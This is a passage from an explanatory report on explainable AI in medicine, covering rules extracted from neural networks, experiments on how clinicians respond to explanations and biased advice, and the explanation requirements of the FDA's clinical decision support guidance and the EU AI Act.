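Checking semantic validity takes people with medical knowledge. For *Import What You Need* (2026), two physicians independently reviewed 240 templates of medical knowledge intended for use with patient records, without knowing where each template came from or how well it performed. Every medical relation was correct in 96.7% of the templates for common diagnoses and 90.8% of those for rare ones, so errors were more frequent for rare diagnoses, where doctors are also less likely to notice them. Reviewers of extracted rules could likewise judge a rule's conditions before seeing its accuracy, so that high accuracy doesn't lead them to excuse a threshold that makes no sense.

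## What happens when clinicians are given explanations

A doctor in the middle of a shift may never look for the fault in a rule like the one about asthma, even though a reviewer with time and a list of questions can find it. Only experiments with people can therefore show whether explanations improve decisions. Some of these experiments measure whether experts would use a set of rules and others measure whether people can follow it, but good results on either measure don't guarantee better diagnoses.

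### Which rules experts accept

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, asked two neurologists how willing they would be to use machine-made rules to screen for early dementia. A program called FOCL had learned the rules directly from patient records, without a neural network, using age, sex, education and the answers to two standard tests of memory and orientation. One rule classifies patients as normal if they have more than five years of education, don't know the date and can't name a nearby street.

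The last two conditions are signs of dementia. They can end up in a rule for healthy patients because FOCL adds conditions one at a time, and by the end of a rule so few patients remain that a useless condition can look informative. Pazzani and colleagues prevented this by specifying, for each item, whether a higher value makes dementia more or less likely, and restricting FOCL to conditions that matched. Accuracy was 90.7% with this restriction and 90.6% without it, even though an average of 2.13 of the 4.65 conditions in each unrestricted list went in the wrong direction. When the researchers reversed the restriction, accuracy was still 88.1%. Accuracy is therefore a very weak test of whether rules make medical sense.

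Each neurologist rated 32 rule lists from 0 to 10, half of them made with the restriction.

| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, unrestricted lists | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating, restricted lists | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and wrong-way conditions | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |

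The second neurologist's ratings are better evidence, because the first had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim. The length of a list hardly affected the second neurologist's ratings, but all the lists were short, so this result doesn't apply to a set of 48 rules. A rating of 2.38 suggests that this neurologist would rarely have used even the restricted lists.

The same team later repeated the comparison with a second dataset, on the risk of intellectual disability. In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), Pazzani, Mani and Shankle report that experts were again more willing, on average, to use the restricted rules, which were at least as accurate as the others.

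A researcher could apply the same restriction when extracting rules from a network. That makes sense if the rules will replace the network, but it is risky if they are meant to explain it. If the pneumonia network had learned that asthma lowers risk, the restricted rules could not include that relationship, and the clinicians would approve them without learning about the fault.

### How length and layout affect reading

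Huysmans and colleagues (2011) had inexperienced users answer questions about the same kind of model shown as decision tables, decision trees and rules. A decision table lists the possible combinations of conditions with one outcome for each, so a reader can go straight to the combination that fits. Users answered fastest, most accurately and most confidently with the tables, which they also preferred. Many short rule sets could be printed as tables, but these soon become unwieldy as conditions are added, since ten yes-or-no conditions can need 1,024 entries.

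Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured what slows people down when they read rules. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of 367, excluding the others mainly because they failed the practice questions. Participants read rules about which drugs would treat an imaginary alien's symptoms or, in another version, which foods it would like, so they could not rely on what they already knew. The table shows the estimated change, in seconds, in the time taken to answer correctly.

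| Change to the rules | Medical version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more item in each conclusion | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out inside the rules instead of named and defined separately | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of a relevant condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Repetition had no statistically significant effect. The evidence on length is less clear, because the paper's text reports a significant effect only in the food version, while the published regression results are stronger for the medical version.

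A "concept" here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. Leandro's heart formula has two, "low risk" and "reserve", which a reader must work out before reaching "disease". Lage and colleagues found that people were faster when such combinations were written out in full, contrary to their expectation that naming them would help. Practice might change this, since a cardiologist who used a term every day would no longer need to look it up.

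None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. Deciding whether an answer would change if one finding changed took participants 9 to 21 seconds longer than working out the answer itself, and they usually made more mistakes. Clinicians often face this kind of question, for example when a glucose result is near a threshold and a repeat test might fall on the other side.

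### Rules in an insulin task

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested whether rules help people make decisions. Healthy volunteers imagined they had type 1 diabetes and used three facts about the day, such as the temperature or planned exercise, to choose a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. A simulated system gave them advice. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule with the threshold that separated this advice from the alternative. Instead of the rule, a third group saw two similar past situations, one on each side of the threshold. Each of the two experiments had 45 participants, or about 15 per group.

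In the first experiment, the system was always right. After 18 practice situations, participants saw 30 new ones, predicted the system's advice and picked the fact that had decided it. Rules made people significantly better at picking the deciding fact, but not at predicting the advice. Even without explanations, people picked the right fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. People who had seen rules also felt they understood the system better than people who had seen no explanation. Across all participants, this feeling had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.007).

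The system in the second experiment was wrong a third of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. For instance, it raised the dose when the temperature was above 31°C, although the correct threshold was 26°C. Participants got feedback during practice, so they could learn when the system made mistakes. Those who saw rules, which stated the system's thresholds, still followed its advice more often than those who saw no explanation, and they did not make significantly more correct decisions.

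Automation bias means following a computer's advice despite good reason to doubt it. This experiment provides only weak evidence that rules increase it. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and only after van der Waa and colleagues excluded one participant who had followed the advice just a third of the time. The effect of the past examples was much clearer (p < 0.001). With groups this small, the experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement in decisions. The participants were not patients, who might know from experience that a threshold was wrong.

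### Clinicians working with AI advice

The largest of these experiments with clinicians used a different kind of explanation. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. The model was deliberately biased for three of the six. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations.

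| | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (before rounding), but this gain was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Explanations might have restored up to about two-thirds of the lost accuracy, but it is very unlikely that they restored all of it.

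Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the explanations were heat maps on the chest X-rays. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density, but clinicians had to notice this and work out what it meant.

A faithful extracted rule would be "if age is at least 80, then pneumonia", which is much easier to understand than a coloured patch over a bone but might not be easier to reject. Pneumonia is more common in old age, so a busy doctor could accept the rule. She would only see that the model gives age far too much weight if the rule had no other conditions or if she compared it with the patient's other findings. The effect Jabbour and colleagues measured may therefore differ in size for rules. Their warning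 about advice still applies, because clinicians' accuracy fell sharply when the model was wrong, with or without an explanation.

A smaller experiment also found little benefit from image highlights. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, then with highlights as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, or about 46 more correct answers over 875 readings. Adding the highlights raised it to 88.5%, or about seven more correct answers, which was not a significant difference. Part of the gain from the predictions may come from looking at the scans a second time.

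Newer experiments test explanations written by language models. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, compared several formats in a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments. DHInsights describes a dermatology study in which such explanations persuaded lay people with plausible-sounding reasoning about unclear images. Trained clinicians were much more resistant when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement. Experiments with lay people, such as van der Waa and colleagues', may therefore overstate how easily explanations would mislead doctors.

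### Persuasion can look like better judgement

An explanation can raise accuracy by making people follow advice more often, as long as the advice is usually right. Suppose a network gives a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them, and a persuasive explanation halves how often the doctor overrides it, whether it is right or wrong. An informative explanation would instead help her recognize which diagnoses are wrong.

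| | Follows correct advice | Overrides wrong advice | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 76 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 |
| Informative explanation | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation improves the doctor's accuracy by two points, but she catches only 6 of the network's 20 errors instead of 12. If the network's accuracy later fell, for example at a hospital with different patients, she would do worse than with no explanation.

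For this reason, an experiment has to include wrong advice and report those cases separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct. Persuasive and informative explanations would both raise accuracy when the advice is correct, so the result can't distinguish between them. The paper also notes that wrong advice could impair performance.

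### What users want and what helps them

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients responded to clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change to get a different result.

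Extracted rules are well suited to counterfactuals. For example, the Pima rule would reclassify a woman with a glucose of 160 and a body mass index of 30 as "healthy" if her glucose were 151 or lower. This does not mean that lowering her glucose would prevent diabetes, though a patient could easily hear it that way. Rules are a poor source of the causes and mechanisms that both groups valued, since the asthma rule was accurate for a reason that was not in the data. Satisfaction is also a weak guide to usefulness, because van der Waa and colleagues' participants could feel that they understood the system without being able to predict its advice.

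Mingels (2026), *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalyses 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians cared more about how to use a result and what to do next. The clinicians largely relied on institutions to establish whether a system could be trusted. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that clinicians want more than the rule itself. For example, "Bare nuclei at least 6, so malignant" gives a reason for a classification but doesn't tell the doctor whether to repeat the needle test, order a biopsy or refer the patient.

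Information about an AI system's reliability may help more than an explanation of its output, provided the information is specific enough. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws on a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI system's performance. Showing how the system had performed on similar earlier cases improved decisions, especially when the system was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. Participants whose decisions improved did not report understanding the system any better. The paper makes recommendations for physicians, but its summary doesn't describe the participants as clinicians, so the effect needs to be confirmed in medical practice.

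Extracted rules offer a natural way to provide this information, because each rule defines a group of similar patients. For a patient covered by the weakest of the five breast cancer rules (with the corrected class names), a screen could show that the rule classified 39 earlier lumps as benign and that three of them, about one in 13, were cancer. A doctor could reasonably order another test on that basis. The overall accuracy of the rules, 96%, is the kind of information that did not help.

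With only 39 patients, the true share of cancers could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%, so the screen should show the counts as well as the percentage. If the hospital uses the network for the diagnosis, the figures should describe how often the network was right for patients covered by the rule, because the rule itself could have been right more or less often.

### The "false hope" argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that existing explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They object to relying on them at the bedside, but accept that explanations can help developers and auditors find faults in a system.

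The part of an X-ray highlighted by a heat map may contain both a sign of disease and something irrelevant. The clinician has to guess which of them affected the network's output. She is likely to assume that the network used the sign she would have used, and so to feel reassured whether or not its reasoning was sound.

Their next objection is that explanations have errors of their own, and usually no guarantee of how well they perform. When an explanation looks wrong, the clinician can't tell whether the diagnosis is wrong or only the explanation, and the diagnosis may be wrong even when the explanation looks right. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should rely on thorough validation, meaning tests of the system's performance in many different groups of patients. They point out that doctors already prescribe drugs such as paracetamol without fully understanding how they work,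 because there is good evidence that the drugs are effective.

Rudin shares much of this distrust but concludes that hospitals should use readable models in the first place. The experiments give limited support to Hatherley and colleagues' defence of approximate explanations. In van der Waa and colleagues' study, rules helped volunteers identify the deciding fact, which is a form of understanding, but did not measurably improve their decisions.

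There is some evidence that an explanation can help even when the AI is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied lay people reading radiology reports. When participants started with a wrong answer and then saw a wrong AI prediction, seeing the explanation for that prediction moved their judgements towards the correct answer. The paper suggests that explanations prompt people to reflect on their own decisions. The study doesn't show whether this also happens with experienced doctors, who have less time and more confidence in their first answer.

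### How much of the argument applies to rules

The objection to heat maps applies only partly to rules. A rule specifies the measurement and the threshold, so the clinician doesn't have to guess what the network responded to. She may still have to guess why it responded that way, and people easily invent reasons, as some researchers did for the backwards chest pain result in the Cleveland data.

Rules can also offer stronger guarantees than most explanations. Researchers can measure their fidelity on new patients and sometimes prove that a rule holds for every possible input. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, apply such guarantees to single patients. Their explanation is a minimal set of the patient's findings that is enough to determine the model's answer, whatever the other findings are. Craven's rule "1 and 2 and not 5" has the same property.

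Sonna and Grastien use these explanations to check whether a model respects "critical symptoms", which are findings that are enough on their own for clinicians to make a diagnosis. For each patient with such a symptom, the program works as follows:

1. Check whether the model classifies the patient as ill. If not, record a misclassification.
2. Set the critical symptom aside and check whether the patient's other findings still guarantee the diagnosis.
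3. If they do, record a mismatch with clinical reasoning, because the model can reach the diagnosis without the symptom.

This test is strict. If a patient has a critical symptom and overwhelming evidence from other tests, a sensible doctor could also reach the diagnosis with or without the symptom, yet the program would record a mismatch. The guarantee also covers only the model's answer, so a rule can force the diagnosis "malignant" for every possible input and still be wrong about many patients.

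Ghassemi and colleagues' point about persuasion applies at least as much to rules as to heat maps. A short rule looks like the criteria doctors learn in training, so it may seem more authoritative than its evidence justifies. Their call for validation also applies fully to rules, because clinicians cannot tell from reading a rule or a network how often it is right.

But clinicians who read a rule can find faults that validation misses. Testing the asthma rule on more records would not have exposed its fault, and a randomised trial could have done so only by sending some patients with asthma home. Doctors found the problem beforehand by reading the rule. Similarly, the clinician who reviewed Ngan and colleagues' chest X-ray rules rejected the conditions about the collarbone before any hospital used them. In both cases, the readers were looking for faults and had no patient waiting. The case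 for extracted rules is therefore stronger for reviewing a system before use than for giving doctors extra information on screen.

An experiment could test the second use by randomly assigning clinicians to see a network's diagnosis with or without its extracted rule, and including enough cases in which the network is wrong. It could also adapt a test from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, in which clinicians chose insulin doses alone, then with the AI's suggested dose, and then with an explanation whose reasons the researchers had secretly shuffled. For extracted rules, this would mean showing some clinicians a rule taken from a different patient. If they followed the network's advice as readily as clinicians shown the correct rule, the presence of a rule would be persuading them, regardless of its content.

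## What regulators require clinicians to be able to review

In the United States, software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations. The European Union has no such exemption for diagnostic software, and its AI Act will add requirements on transparency and human oversight from August 2028.

### The four criteria in the United States

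Congress created the American exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the Act in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if its intended purpose meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
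2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review independently the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

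The first criterion excludes several systems that researchers have made readable. Ngan and colleagues' network analyses chest X-rays, and FlowXAI analyses fluorescence signals from blood cells, so both would be devices no matter how clear their rules were. The FDA counts a single blood glucose result as medical information but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that applied rules to the Pima features, or to nine scores that a pathologist typed in, could therefore pass the first two criteria.

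A rule that outputs "malignant" is unlikely to meet the third criterion, because the FDA doesn't regard a specific diagnosis as a recommendation. Under its 2026 revision, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The two-condition breast cancer rule would probably not qualify for this exception, since about one in 18 of the lumps it classifies as benign is malignant. A developer could instead have the software list options for the doctor to consider, such as repeating the needle test or ordering a biopsy.

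A five-year diabetes forecast would probably fare better under the FDA's new enforcement policy. An earlier FDA graphic listed risk scores among the outputs that make software a device, but an official said at a public briefing in March 2026 that the new policy covers a single risk score where giving one is clinically appropriate. The briefing is transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

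Software that fails a criterion is a device, and the FDA may require evidence that it is safe and effective before the developer can sell it. The fourth criterion therefore helps determine how much of the checking the regulator does and how much the clinician does.

### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

The FDA issued its previous final guidance on 28 September 2022. The law firm McDermott, in McDermott's *FDA Issues Long-Awaited Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022), read it as a sign that more products would count as devices. According to the FDA briefing, the 2026 revision did not fundamentally change the recommended disclosures for the fourth criterion. A developer should provide:

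1. The intended use, the intended users and the intended patients.
2. The inputs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they need.
3. A plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies.
4. Relevant information about the individual patient, including anything unknown, such as missing or unexpected values.

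These disclosures would prevent some of the errors in the benchmark datasets. For a rule from the Pima data, the developer would have to explain that "glucose" means the level two hours after a sugary drink, not a fasting level. If a woman had no insulin result, the developer would have to show on the screen that it was missing instead of silently treating it as zero.

The 2026 revision adds that developers should describe their underlying sources in plain language and put the information most relevant to the decision first, to avoid overloading the reader. The 1,573 rules that REM-D extracted for one breast cancer task would be hard to present this way.

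Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the revision also moves the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, without clarifying which decisions are "time-critical". The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry can't review the basis of a recommendation properly and is more prone to automation bias. Even a readable rule would therefore fail the fourth criterion if the clinician had no time to read it. The FDA's examples of devices include software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours and software that raises an alarm for sepsis.

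All of this is guidance, not law. Developers may use another approach as long as it enables independent review.

A hypothetical product among the FDA's examples shows how much detail the agency expects. In Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, the product is software that reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report, then lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses its purpose, users, patients and summary performance. It still fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't tell which information it took from the record, whether the validation data were independent, how the cases were distributed across sites and patient groups, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

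Extracted rules would mainly help with the last of these problems. They might also reveal some of the network's inputs, but it could use others that appear in no rule. The rules contain nothing about the validation data.

### When the network decides and the rules explain

Suppose a developer uses a network to find rules, then discards the network and sells software that applies the rules. The rules are the complete logic behind each recommendation. A doctor can compare the patient's values with the rules' conditions, much as she would with a clinical guideline, and the FDA gives that kind of matching as an example of useful information. If the developer also provides good disclosures about the data and validation, it has a strong case under the fourth criterion.

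The case is weaker if the network makes the recommendation and the rules only accompany it. The Act requires that the doctor be able to review the basis for the recommendations the software presents. Here the basis is the network's calculation, which the rules only approximate. In the earlier example of rules with 95% fidelity, the doctor would see a rule for "healthy" beside nearly a third of the network's "ill" warnings. All of those patients were ill, so reviewing the rule could lead her to dismiss a correct warning.

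Even when the two agree, a doctor might approve a rule about glucose when the network had relied mainly on age.

A developer could reply that the law doesn't require doctors to follow the network's arithmetic. *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (FDA Law Blog, 2017), published soon after Congress passed the Act, argued that "independently review" surely can't mean understanding the code and algorithms. On that reading, the doctor needs to see the clinical basis of the recommendation. The FDA's position is compatible with this. An official said at the March briefing that software using a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. Nobody can follow such a model's calculations by hand.

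None of the FDA's published examples covers a network with extracted rules beside it, so what follows is a prediction. The rules alone probably would not be enough, because a doctor could review them thoroughly and still learn little about why the network flagged a particular patient. The developer would have a better case if the screen warned the doctor whenever the rules and the network disagreed, and showed how often the network had been right for patients covered by the same rule. Explanations like those of Sonna and Grastien would help more, because they identify which of the patient's findings guarantee the model's answer.

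The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to replace the network with its rules, but this could be worse for patients. In the same example, doctors would be able to trace the recommendation completely, but the software would miss most of the ill patients.

### The European Union's AI Act

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, one reason for the law is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. The Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, if the device rules require an outside body to assess the product. Most diagnostic software falls into this group.

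A product would probably still fall under the Act if extracted rules replaced its network. The Act's official categories for assessing AI include expert systems and other symbolic AI, and an explanatory passage excludes only systems with rules defined solely by people.

Three articles of the Act bear on explanations:

- **Article 13 (transparency)** requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output.
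- **Article 14 (human oversight)** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.
- **Article 86 (right to an explanation)** lets a person ask the deployer about a decision that significantly affects her and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

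A hospital could use extracted rules as one of its tools for interpreting a network's output under Article 14. Rules with low fidelity could lead a doctor to misinterpret that output.

Article 86 applies only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency but not diagnosis in general. A woman whose biopsy was delayed because a network classified her lump as benign would therefore usually have no right to an explanation under this article, although other laws, such as those on data protection, might give her one.

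The AI Act and the medical device rules apply together. The manufacturer goes through the usual device assessment, and the assessors also check the AI Act's requirements, including Articles 13 and 14. This arrangement may change, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows the Commission to limit these requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The current dates are:

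| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act applies, including Article 86 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which requirements it will limit |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, apply to medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

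The postponement covered the rules that classify a system as high-risk, but not Article 86. It is therefore doubtful whether a patient could rely on the article before December 2027.

A manufacturer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must still meet the requirements by the 2030 deadline. The device rules already require manufacturers to provide clinical evidence for their products.

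The 2028 date may not be final for medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) included changes to both the device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws. The July regulation moved machinery to a part of that list where Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. It did not move medical devices, but if they were moved in the same way, neither article would apply to them directly.

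### No fidelity threshold and no confirmed product

Neither the American nor the European texts set a minimum fidelity for an explanation. They don't require a particular method, such as extracted rules or heat maps, and they don't require developers to choose a readable model over a network or to show that retraining produces the same rules. A company could report its network's accuracy in full and display rules beside each result, but never publish how often the rules agree with the network. A regulator might object that this omits material information, but the company would not have missed any stated threshold.

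The FDA may ask for usability testing if it doubts that software meets the fourth criterion, which requires that doctors be able to review a recommendation. However, an official said that the agency has no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would be enough.

European technical standards may eventually be more precise, and the Act presumes that a system complies if it follows them. But progress has been slow: according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on how providers manage quality.

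No authorised diagnostic product has been confirmed to use rules extracted from a neural network. The FDA names none in its guidance or at its briefing, and the extraction studies report only tests on datasets. The closest cases don't extract rules from a network. The image system used at the University of Wisconsin Hospitals separated lumps with a plane, and FlowXAI learns its rules directly from data. FlowXAI's public site also warns against diagnostic use.

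Such a product may still exist. A manufacturer may have used extracted rules during development without mentioning them in public documents. Software that met all four American criteria would need no authorisation, so it would not appear on a list of authorised devices. Short rule sets that use ordinary test results are the most likely to meet those criteria, and are therefore the hardest to find in official records.
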